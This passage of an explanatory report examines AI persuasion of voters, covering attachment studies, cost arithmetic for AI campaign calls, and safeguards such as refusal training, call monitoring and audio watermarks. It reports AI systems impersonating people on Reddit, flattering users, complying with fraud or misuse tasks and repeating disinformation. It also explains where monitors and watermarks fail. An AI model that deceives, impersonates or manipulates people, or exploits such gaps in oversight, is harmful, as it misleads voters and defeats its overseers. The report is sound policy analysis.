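Failing to check a chatbot's answers also matters only if checking helps. In Yazan's experiment, people who opened more pages did not do measurably better on the questions the chatbot had got wrong. This was a hard test, because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources were confusing. But *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), in which people could use web search, a chatbot or both, also found no significant link between checking and reaching the right answer. People who used only the chatbot hardly checked at all. The voter's invented statute should be easier to expose, since a search would not find it.

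Suspicion may not protect people much from persuasion. In Kalla's experiment, people who had the single, openly persuasive conversation noticed the attempt, but their views still shifted. They rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher for bias, than people who had chatted about something harmless did. Seeming human isn't necessary either, since Hackenburg's text AI was more persuasive when it seemed less human.

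### A month of talking to ChatGPT

One conversation may be too short for trust to grow, but the trial in which people disclosed more about themselves in text than in speech lasted four weeks. For that trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. The instructions for the engaging voice changed what it said as well as how it sounded.

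The table shows how the voice groups differed from the text group at the end, after adjusting for people's starting levels and time spent with the chatbot.

| Outcome | Scale | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic (compulsive or harmful) use | 1 to 5 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

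People who used voice did slightly better on every measure than those who typed. The differences are statistically significant but tiny. The largest, 0.11 on the dependence scale, equals less than 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Few people were very dependent to begin with, and the average dependence score after the first week was 1.45 out of 5.

Adjusting for time spent makes the voices look better than they might otherwise. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 5.6 with the neutral one, compared with 4.4 in text, and those who spent longer tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial. The adjustment hides one way a voice could do harm if long use causes those problems, but not if lonely people simply talk for longer. Researchers can't tell from the trial which explanation is right, because participants chose how long to talk.

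The voices' advantages also faded among heavy users. As daily use rose, people with the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than people who typed for similar lengths of time. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they can't say whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people more or less lonely.

### Models that seek a relationship

Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight text model, ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly. To do this, they found a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with warm, personal, self-disclosing replies, then added or subtracted it at different strengths. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or UK policy.

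| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding models, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| How engaging the conversations were | +7.4 |
| How helpful they were | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance, including acting on the AI's advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

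The friendly models began 11 points ahead of the cold ones on how engaging they were, but their lead had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Sadness at parting, however, grew over the month, and it grew faster with the friendly models. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a warning sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly model instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern.

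Attachment peaked when friendliness was at about half its maximum strength, and the friendliest version put people off. A campaign that wanted voters to grow fond of its assistant would therefore have to limit how friendly it was.

The friendly models had no measurable effect on people's wellbeing. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects over a month, good or bad, but they provide little evidence about rare cases of serious harm.

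In 2026, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested a different kind of warmth, an AI's affirmation of its user's views, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They divided 1,364 people into four groups. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas every other day for three weeks with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, while the fourth had no AI. People with the affirming AI felt more understood and were more inclined to follow its advice than people with the neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They did not spend less time with other people, become less intellectually humble or feel less understood by other humans.

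### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

No published experiment appears to have shown that attachment to an AI makes it more persuasive. A direct test would have to create different levels of attachment and then measure how much the AI changed people's minds, and these trials did not do both. Half of Kirk's participants spent a month discussing policy with a friendly or a cold AI, but the reported results are about the AI and the participants' wellbeing, not their views on the policies.

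The indirect evidence is mixed. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a text AI on five consecutive days. They felt closer to it each day and became more willing to take its advice. Both trends might come from familiarity, or from finding the advice good, without one causing the other. In Ibrahim's longer trial, people felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, but their intention to act on the advice did not grow, though it was higher with the affirming AI.

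Akbulut and colleagues also tested gullibility directly. At the end of the five days, the AI suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ones. People whose AI remembered earlier conversations or knew their background did not accept more impossible suggestions than people with an ordinary model. This is reassuring about personalization, but it leaves open whether attachment makes people more gullible, because the personalized models hadn't made people feel any closer to them.

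Kalla's experiment comes closest to testing persuasion by a familiar assistant. Participants used the platform for four weeks before the covert arguments began, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.060 standard deviations among those who trusted the platform, compared with 0.021 among those who didn't. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), and the arguments persuaded so little overall that trust had little effect to amplify. The experiment also tested open persuasion, where trust could have made more difference, but it used a separate chatbot inside the final survey instead of the assistant participants had come to know.

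A little rapport may make an AI more persuasive within a single session. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), each participant joined a text chat with two AI agents, one arguing for a position and the other listening. People changed their attitudes more when the listening agent gave in than when it held out, and most when the session also included an icebreaker. They responded socially to the machines, with a measured effect on their opinions, but the listening agent's example was the main influence, and a short icebreaker is not the same as attachment. Friendliness alone may do little to persuade people, since flattery didn't predict opinion change in Frantzi's spoken conversations.

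Kirk's method could settle whether attachment makes an AI more persuasive. After a month with a friendly or a cold model, each participant would have one conversation in which an AI openly argued for a policy. That AI would be either the familiar one or an unfamiliar one, chosen at random. If attachment matters, familiarity should give the friendly model a larger advantage than it gives the cold one. With 900 people in each of two groups and a standard deviation of 20 points, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.6 points. Having some participants use voice for the month and others use text would show whether voice adds to the effect.

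Attachment could also matter even if it makes no argument more convincing, because a person who enjoys an assistant's company keeps coming back, and each visit is another chance to bring up the election. Participants in Fang's study spent about 40% more time with the engaging voice than with text, though some of that is because speech is slower.

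## What a persuasive AI call costs, and what limits its reach

A voter who enjoys an assistant's company gives it her time for nothing. A campaign that phones her out of the blue pays for the attempt whether or not she picks up. The price of changing one voter's mind therefore depends on how many calls fail as well as on how well the caller argues:

cost per person persuaded = cost of all attempted contacts ÷ (number who stay to the end × share of them who change their view)

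The cost of all attempted contacts covers every number dialed, including those where no one answers. The completion rate is the number of people who stay to the end divided by the number dialed. The share who change their view is measured against a control group. Most of the experiments report average shifts on an opinion scale, which can't go into the formula because they aren't shares of people.

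### A worked example

OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1. That pays for the voice layer only, and the text model behind it costs extra.

The effect size has to come from a study of text chats, an earlier one by the team that compared four chatbots with a campaign ad. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue for the same policy on college tuition. Five weeks later, support was about 5 percentage points higher than in the control group. The median chat contained about 357 words, counting both sides. At 126 words a minute, the pace of Frantzi's spoken conversations, it would take just under three minutes, about as long as the calls in *The Sound of Persuasion*.

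A three-minute call costs 15 cents for the voice. Chen's team paid about 5 cents per conversation for its text model, so the total is about 20 cents. If everyone stayed to the end and 5% were persuaded, the campaign would pay $0.20 ÷ 0.05 = $4 per person persuaded. If a failed attempt used 12 seconds of voice time on average (an invented figure), each one would add 1 cent. These estimates leave out phone charges, voter lists and staff.

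Most people won't stay on an unsolicited AI call about politics. No published study appears to report how many voters do, so the nearest evidence is about campaign texts. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at a firm that sells AI texting says 5% to 10% of people respond and 10% to 20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts, which works out to 0.5% to 2% of everyone texted. In a campaign Tadepalli cites, only 1.7% of targeted voters responded and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which works out to 0.17% to 0.34% of those targeted.

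The table applies these rates to a campaign that dials 100,000 numbers.

| Completion rate | Where the rate comes from | Completed calls | Total cost | People persuaded | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Invented, optimistic | 10,000 | $2,900 | 500 | $5.80 |
| 2% | Texting firm, high end | 2,000 | $1,380 | 100 | $13.80 |
| 0.5% | Texting firm, low end | 500 | $1,095 | 25 | $43.80 |
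| 0.2% | One campaign's texts | 200 | $1,038 | 10 | $103.80 |

The AI is equally persuasive in every row, yet the cost per person persuaded rises 18-fold from top to bottom. At the lowest completion rate, failed calls account for $99.80 of the cost of each changed mind, or 96%. The campaign would also run out of voters before it ran out of money, since changing 10,000 minds would take 2 million calls at a completion rate of 10% and 100 million at 0.2%.

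The lowest rate may be too low for calls, because three minutes on the phone takes less effort from a voter than an hour of texting. But voters may also be less willing to answer an unknown number than to glance at a text.

The 5-point effect is also uncertain. Chen's team compared transcripts and found that people recruited through ads on Meta's platforms engaged less with the chatbot than survey participants did. If the effect in ordinary life were 1 point, every cost in the table would be five times as high. But a campaign that called just before polling day could count on the immediate effect, which was about 13 points in the same experiment, and this would cut every cost by about 60%.

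### Where the $48 estimate comes from

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that chatbot persuasion cost $48 to $75 per voter in a study by Chen's team, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The study, published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026, covers typed chats, not calls. Its 2025 version, which gives $74 as the upper figure, explains how the researchers calculated these costs.

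The researchers first found that chatbots and human advocates on video were about equally persuasive. In an experiment with 5,198 people, typed chats and a three-minute video of a teacher had almost the same effect, both immediately and five weeks later. In another, with 5,267 people and three issues, chats did no better than 30- to 60-second campaign ads. They then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot.

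| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Ads on Meta offering $1 for a chat | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

Paying people lowered the total cost because far more of them accepted the offer. In the Meta estimates, a conversation counts once the person has sent one message. Of the 102 people who chatted for a dollar, 73 sent a second message, and counting only those 73 raises the cost per voter from $53 to about $73.

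For the traditional method, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest, which reduced the lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. At $50 per 1,000 views, that comes to $100 per voter persuaded. They kept the chatbot's full survey effect.

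The comparison depends almost entirely on this choice. With the median expert's 14%, the ads would cost about $7 per voter. They would cost less than even the lowest chatbot estimate as long as they kept more than about 2% of their survey effect. Chen and colleagues are open about the uneven treatment, and it makes sense for researchers who want to avoid understating a new danger, but it gives a campaign little reason to switch from ads to chatbots. The estimates also count a changed opinion about tuition as a vote, although a person can be persuaded on tuition and still vote as before.

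The researchers concluded that traditional methods scale better for now, because people see an unskippable ad whether or not they are interested, while a chatbot needs volunteers. Prolific has about 110,000 active US users, and reaching all of them would win an estimated 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta ad to 130 million adults would win about 57,000, and perhaps fewer if the sponsor weren't a university. A month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes.

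Oddly, the Meta figure is higher than the YouTube one. The case for traditional methods rests on doubt that people would keep clicking on the Meta ad at the same rate, and on the large discount applied to YouTube. With the median expert's 14%, the month of YouTube ads would win about 294,000 votes.

### Human phone banks and automated fraud

A human phone bank wastes just as much time on people who don't answer, and that time costs more. At a hypothetical wage of $18 an hour, a caller costs 30 cents a minute, six times the price of GPT-Live-1's voice. With a completion rate of 2% and the other assumptions unchanged, each person persuaded costs $76.80 with a human caller and $13.80 with an AI. If voters hang up more readily on machines, the AI's cost advantage shrinks, and it disappears once the AI's completion rate falls below about 0.27%.

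The calculation assumes that both callers are equally persuasive, but human debt collectors did better than AI ones in the loan study. It also leaves out volunteers, who cost a campaign little per hour but are hard to recruit in large numbers. An AI system can hold thousands of text conversations in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Cheap labor may not revive phone campaigning, though. The head of a texting company told NPR that phone banks had dwindled as landlines died out.

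For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026), Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues had 4,100 US adults listen to recordings of scam calls or read transcripts of them. Overall, 16.5% would or might have complied. The researchers estimate that phone fraud loses money with human callers at US wages but is economically viable with several AI voice systems. They conclude that the main risk at present comes from the economics of automation, not from superhuman persuasion.

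*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the team's own summary, describes the AI callers as roughly breaking even, so "viable" is a generous description. Recovering the cost of building such a system would take many months of nonstop calling. The 16.5% figure includes people who were unsure, and the calls put none of the participants' own money at risk. If fewer people comply in real life, the calls would lose money. But a single fraud victim can be worth thousands of dollars, so a criminal can manage with a much lower success rate than a political campaign that gains one vote per successful call.

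### Cheap content and scarce attention

AI has made persuasive content very cheap. The $150 that Kramer paid for his recording comes to 1.6 cents for each of the 9,581 calls. The cost of the voice hardly matters when a campaign has to buy attention at the prices paid in Chen's unpaid Meta campaign. There, a conversation cost $3.68, of which 5 cents paid for the chatbot's side and $3.63 paid for ads to attract someone to talk to. A free model would have lowered the cost per persuaded voter from $74 to $73, and replacing the typed chat with a 20-cent phone call would have raised it to $77.

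In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) argue that cheap chatbots will help campaigns that lack large budgets and staff. One such campaign was that of Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. He told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI," but his team used AI chatbots to text voters. Chatbots save a campaign like his money on staff, but it still has to get strangers to reply.

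Foreign influence operations have also struggled to find an audience. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Because nobody else was replying to their posts, many operations had ChatGPT write the replies.

Tadepalli's evidence from the 2026 midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Many things can make a party beat its polls, and the Republicans might have done worse without the ads. An AI-generated ad is also a static message, so its failure wouldn't show that AI conversations fail to persuade.

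Low prices can lead campaigns to exhaust voters' attention. Jessica Alter, who chairs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. A voter in Cleveland described getting up to five political texts a day and being "super, super annoyed." When another call costs a cent, campaigns have a reason to make more of them, which gives voters a reason to stop answering. In the worked example, a fall in the completion rate from 2% to 0.5% more than triples the cost of persuading someone, even though the price of the AI hasn't changed.

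Campaigns may keep making AI calls even if hardly anyone changes their mind, because the information they collect about voters could justify the expense. Texting bots already record what voters care about, and campaigns use the answers to shape later messages.

### Does persuasion in experiments become influence in the world?

Simon argued in September 2026 that it mostly doesn't. He accepts that AI can change people's minds in a conversation and that persuasion is now "dirt cheap," at least in theory. But he thinks persuasiveness is the easy part, getting someone's attention is hard, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He expects both numbers in the formula's denominator to be much smaller outside experiments. In an earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he also wrote that people are skeptical of political messages in general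 and find reasons to discount information from sources they dislike.

Response rates to campaign texts support his point about attention. The evidence on fixed views is more mixed, because text chats shifted some voters' views in Lin's election experiments.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Linch counts winning attention as part of persuasion, and puts AI's overall ability between that of an average person and an average professional because AI has had so little visible effect on the world.

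Linch's examples include an experiment outside the laboratory, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum. The AI posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counselor. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of real users did. The readers weren't paid, so payment can't explain the result. But people use the forum to post opinions and invite others to change them, so the AI had an audience that had already offered its attention. The result therefore doesn't contradict Simon's main point.

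The problem of getting a voter's attention largely disappears when the voter starts the conversation. People who use an assistant every day may ask it about a candidate or a tax without a campaign having to get their attention first. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* raises the related concern that everyday digital interactions could shape public opinion over time. It attributes the main risk to scale, speed and coordination more than to any single message.

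Political parties may be able to influence these answers without changing the assistant itself. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study in which chatbots described the Republicans' economic message more coherently than the Democrats'. According to the study, models reproduce a message more coherently when a party frames it consistently across campaign material, official records and news coverage. A party that did this would pay nothing per conversation, so the cost formula would hardly apply. However, the study examined only what chatbots wrote and did not measure whether it changed anyone's opinion.

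Kalla's eight-week experiment measured a shift of one percentage point. If that effect is real and holds more widely, an assistant with 10 million users could move about 100,000 people, more than Chen's highest estimate for a nationwide Meta campaign. But a campaign can't buy this influence by the minute. Whoever controls the assistant has it, so Simon's argument is much less reassuring about a developer, or a government that can pressure one, than about a candidate who phones voters.

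The other reply to Simon is that a small number of votes can decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Under the worked example's assumptions, persuading 537 people takes 10,740 completed calls. At a completion rate of 0.5%, a campaign would have to dial about 2.1 million numbers and spend about $23,500, a trivial sum in a presidential race.

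That estimate still uses the 5-point effect on opinions about tuition, but votes for president are harder to change. If only 0.5% of the people who stayed on the call to the end changed their vote, the campaign would need to dial over 21 million phone numbers, which exceeds Florida's adult population. The opposing campaign can also use an AI caller to win some of those voters back. Close races attract the most campaign messages, so their voters may be the least willing to answer another call.

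## Safeguards, watermarks and disclosure rules

The cost estimates for AI calls do not account for safeguards that could stop a campaign from making them. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning. Developers can also train their models to refuse harmful requests, limit the available voices, monitor conversations as they happen, look for abuse afterwards and watermark the audio. Governments can require consent from the people called, or disclosure that they are talking to an AI. Most of these measures work better against impersonation and bulk calling than against a persuasive argument in an unfamiliar voice.

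### Training to refuse

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by giving it examples and then rewarding good decisions. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes how xAI trained Grok, a text model, on examples of reasoning about its refusal policy. xAI then rewarded it for handling both harmless and harmful requests correctly, so that it wouldn't turn away legitimate questions.

This works well for plainly harmful requests. Grok complied with almost none of several thousand single requests that broke xAI's rules. It did worse as an agent, breaking the rules in 30% of malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment. In a separate audit, Grok cooperated with misuse 32% of the time when its system prompt encouraged it to, compared with 16% for the earlier Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to Grok following system prompts more closely. The developer of a phone agent writes its system prompt,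 so this weakness could matter more for AI callers than for ordinary chat apps.

Misinformation is harder to refuse because the model has to recognize that a claim is false. In the NewsGuard audit, ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live complied with about half of the malicious requests, and Alexa+ with none. Across all three kinds of request, Blachez and colleagues found that Gemini repeated foreign disinformation in 6 of 15 attempts and ChatGPT in 5, but Gemini repeated a health falsehood only once and ChatGPT never did. ChatGPT refused to make a radio segment calling the hepatitis B vaccine unsafe and corrected the claim, but both ChatGPT and Gemini produced a segment falsely reporting that children of Ukrainian oligarchs had died in a fire at a Swiss ski resort.

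This is probably because falsehoods about vaccines are old and well documented, while the fire happened only weeks before the audit came out. If so, refusal training is weakest against new rumors, including any that appear two days before an election.

Amazon credits the accuracy of Alexa+ to its news partners, which include the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers. If Amazon is right, current reporting is a better safeguard than refusal training. NewsGuard agrees, but it has an interest in this conclusion because it licenses data on false claims to AI companies. Alexa+ may also just be more cautious. The audit counted refusals as successes and included no true stories, so it can't show whether Alexa+ would have declined to read accurate news aloud. Alexa+ didn't fail on any of the 20 malicious requests, but with so few requests, its true failure rate could still be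 as high as about 14%.

NewsGuard didn't test the same claims on the assistants in text, so its voice audit can't show whether voice makes a model more or less likely to repeat falsehoods. In an earlier NewsGuard (2025) audit, ten text chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time on average, compared with 22% for ChatGPT Voice and 23% for Gemini Live in the voice audit. The text audit used ten claims and the same three styles of request, according to Euronews (2025), but the claims, models and dates were different. NewsGuard warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that repeating one of its audits even a few weeks later will probably give different answers. The voice audit came out almost five months before GPT-Live.

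### What OpenAI tested before releasing GPT-Live

For its GPT-Live system card, OpenAI built two sets of spoken prompts. One came from real conversations that users had agreed to share, and the other from synthetic speech written to probe difficult cases. OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 with its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. The table shows scores for five of the categories, where 1 is the best possible score.

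| Category | Advanced Voice, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | Advanced Voice, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

GPT-Live-1 did worse than Advanced Voice Mode on real prompts in only one category, emotional reliance, which means depending on the AI for emotional support. OpenAI notes that the drop is not statistically significant. But OpenAI chose the prompts from cases that Advanced Voice Mode had handled poorly, which should favor any new model with different weaknesses, so the lower score is a little more worrying than it looks.

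On the synthetic prompts, by contrast, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI cautions that good results on these prompts may not carry over to real conversations, which tend to be longer and more ambiguous. People become attached to an assistant over weeks, so conversations with real users are probably the better guide. OpenAI is also monitoring emotional reliance now that GPT-Live is in use.

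Internal and external red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, tested GPT-Live for impersonation, scams and manipulation. They worked in several languages, with the model's outer layers of protection switched off. They began before the model had any safety training and did two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. OpenAI reports that the model followed the company's policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default, and that later rounds confirmed that its fixes for other problems worked. It gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how often the model helped with a scam or how hard the testers tried.

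The GPT-Live system card reports no test of misinformation or political persuasion. GPT-Live is far more capable than GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not published results for it like those from the 2024 experiment on GPT-4o's voice.

### Preset voices

GPT-Live speaks in a fixed set of voices, nine in ChatGPT, and OpenAI has added safeguards to stop it from imitating real people. A campaign therefore shouldn't be able to use GPT-Live by itself to make a fake Biden that answers questions. These measures protect against impersonation, which is persuasive because listeners recognize the voice.

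Limiting a system to preset voices does nothing about companies that sell voice cloning, and a caller using a preset voice can still lie about who it is. If the caller in the running example claims to be from the county election office, the voter has no familiar voice to compare it with. The same was probably true of the fake lawyer in the alleged $129 million fraud. Preset voices don't make arguments less persuasive either. Everyone in Busby's phone experiment heard a synthetic voice that didn't belong to anyone they knew.

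### Checks during and after a call

OpenAI checks what both sides say in a live call as the conversation unfolds. A developer can hold back a text reply until a filter has read all of it, but that delay would cause an awkward silence in a call. If the system detects something unsafe, it can steer the model towards a better answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or end the call. The listener may hear the start of a harmful sentence before the system can stop it.

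These checks work only if they can recognize harmful content. A request for instructions to make a weapon is suspicious in almost any context, but "you can't vote in November if you vote today" sounds like ordinary civic information. A classifier would have to know the voting rules to recognize it as false. Paltering is even harder to catch because it misleads people using only true statements.

False alarms limit how forcefully a system for detecting misleading calls can act. Suppose one call in 10,000 is misleading, and a classifier flags half of the misleading calls and 1% of the others. In a million calls, it would correctly flag 50 and wrongly flag about 10,000. If the system ended every flagged call, more than 99% of the calls it ended would not be misleading.

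Monitoring accounts is more promising than judging calls one at a time, because a campaign has to make many calls. If a classifier flags about half of misleading calls and 1% of ordinary ones, an account that made 2,000 misleading calls would collect about 1,000 flags, while an account that made 2,000 ordinary calls would collect about 20. OpenAI uses the same monitoring and enforcement for GPT-Live as for its text models, and it can act against the user as well as the conversation. This kind of safeguard works best against the large-scale persuasion that cheap calls make possible, because flags accumulate as a campaign grows.

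Monitoring by providers is less effective against subtle influence. If an assistant leans slightly towards one party in millions of conversations, no single account will stand out, and the developer may not regard the lean as abuse. No provider monitors open-weight models that people run themselves.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The original version, from December 2023, tracked four risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. The voice experiment with GPT-4o was part of that program.

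On April 15, 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria but did not specify which ones it failed. It argued that many of the problems persuasion poses needed solutions across society, and said it would rely on its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political use and investigations of influence operations.

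Persuasion clearly meets OpenAI's criterion that a risk be measurable, since it is among the easiest AI risks to test on people. There is a stronger case that it fails the criterion that harm be irremediable, because its effects fade and corrections more than reversed them in Costello's experiments. But an election can't be rerun because voters later learn the truth. Persuasion still falls outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because a swung election kills nobody and may do no economic damage. Someone who thinks it would still be a catastrophe disagrees with OpenAI more about the definition than about the evidence.

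Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be removing persuasion from its core risks and leaving it to society, regulators or its existing policies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that persuasion wasn't even among the "research categories," the risks OpenAI studies because they might become severe later.

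European rules have since led OpenAI to address manipulation again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to meet legal requirements in the EU and California, lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. But OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

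Relying on monitoring is reasonable for organized campaigns, which a laboratory test can't reveal, but that is a weak reason not to test. Monitoring can show who is misusing a model but not how much it changes the minds of the people it talks to. A developer that knew a new voice was twice as persuasive could also watch it more closely from the start. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The reasons reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, concerned hacking, not persuasion.

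### What Google and xAI test

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations in a way that could reasonably result in harm on a severe scale. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labels the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for such models, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society has ways to defend itself. Google shares some of this reasoning with OpenAI but still includes manipulation in its framework.

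Google also tests AI manipulation on people. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the AI was least effective on health topics, and that success in one area did not predict success in another. A model that fails to persuade people to buy a food supplement might therefore still persuade them to make a bad investment. Google has used these methods to test Gemini 3 Pro, and next plans to study how audio, video and images affect manipulation.

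xAI relies on a game between two AI models called MakeMeSay. One model tries to get the other to say a secret codeword within 15 turns without using the word itself, and loses if the other guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small, older Grok model. Because the game is simple, xAI concluded from this poor result that Grok posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

Grok 4 won only 13% of its MakeMeSay games, yet in Costello's text experiments it was better than GPT-4o at raising people's belief in conspiracy theories. Getting a model to say a word by accident is evidently a different skill from convincing a person, so a low MakeMeSay score is almost no evidence about how Grok could affect a voter's opinions, in text or in speech.

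OpenAI's 2024 experiment with GPT-4o still appears to be the only persuasion test of a voice model that a major AI company has published.

### How an audio watermark works

Since July 31, 2026, OpenAI has added SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to supported audio from GPT-Live in ChatGPT and in outside developers' products. SynthID converts the sound into a map of its frequencies over time, makes changes too small to hear, and converts the result back into sound. Detection software looks for those changes.

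SynthID uses trained neural networks, but an older, simpler method shows how software can detect an inaudible watermark. Digital audio is a long series of numbers called samples. The generator adds a tiny amount *a*, the watermark's strength, to some samples and subtracts it from others, following a secret pattern of +1s and −1s. The detector multiplies each sample by the matching +1 or −1 and averages the results. The average is close to zero in unmarked audio, because the pattern is unrelated to the sound, and close to *a* in marked audio.

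If the samples have a standard deviation of σ and vary independently, the average of *n* of them has a standard error of σ/√n. Suppose the watermark is one-fiftieth as strong as the sound, so *a* = σ/50. For the average to stand five standard errors above zero, which would happen by chance about once in 3.5 million unmarked clips, the detector needs

n = (5 × 50)² = 62,500 samples.

At 24,000 samples a second, that is 2.6 seconds of speech. Real speech samples are not independent, so a working detector needs a more complex calculation, but longer recordings are still easier to check.

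A traditional phone line carries only 8,000 samples a second, so the detector would need 7.8 seconds of audio even if the watermark survived intact. The watermark might not survive, because phone lines remove very low and high frequencies and compress the rest. Playing a recording through a speaker and recording it again adds echo and background noise. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says watermarks can survive changes such as screenshots, but it gives no detection rates for audio that has gone through a phone line or been re-recorded.

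OpenAI also uses an industry standard called C2PA to attach signed information about a file's origin to some of its content. This information can be more detailed than a watermark, but it is easier to lose, for example when someone converts the file to another format. C2PA can't help a voter who hears a voice on the phone, because the call doesn't come with a file.

### What a watermark can tell the voter

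A voter who gets an AI-generated call urging her not to vote can't hear a watermark in the audio, so it won't help her during the call. OpenAI offers a free tool that checks images, audio files and PDFs, but she would have to record the call and upload the recording. By the time she had a result, she might already have decided to stay home. The tool is more useful to a journalist or an investigator with a suspicious file.

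Detecting the watermark shows that the audio came from OpenAI's tools, but not whether its content is true. An accurate translation of a candidate's speech could carry the same watermark as a fabricated speech.

A negative result is only weak evidence that a clip is authentic. Suppose a journalist has 1,000 suspicious clips, of which 300 are AI-generated, 60 of them with OpenAI's tools. If the detector finds 54 of those 60, the remaining 946 clips include 246 that are AI-generated. A clip that passes has a 26% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 30% before the test. OpenAI's tool therefore reports no conclusion when it finds no signal.

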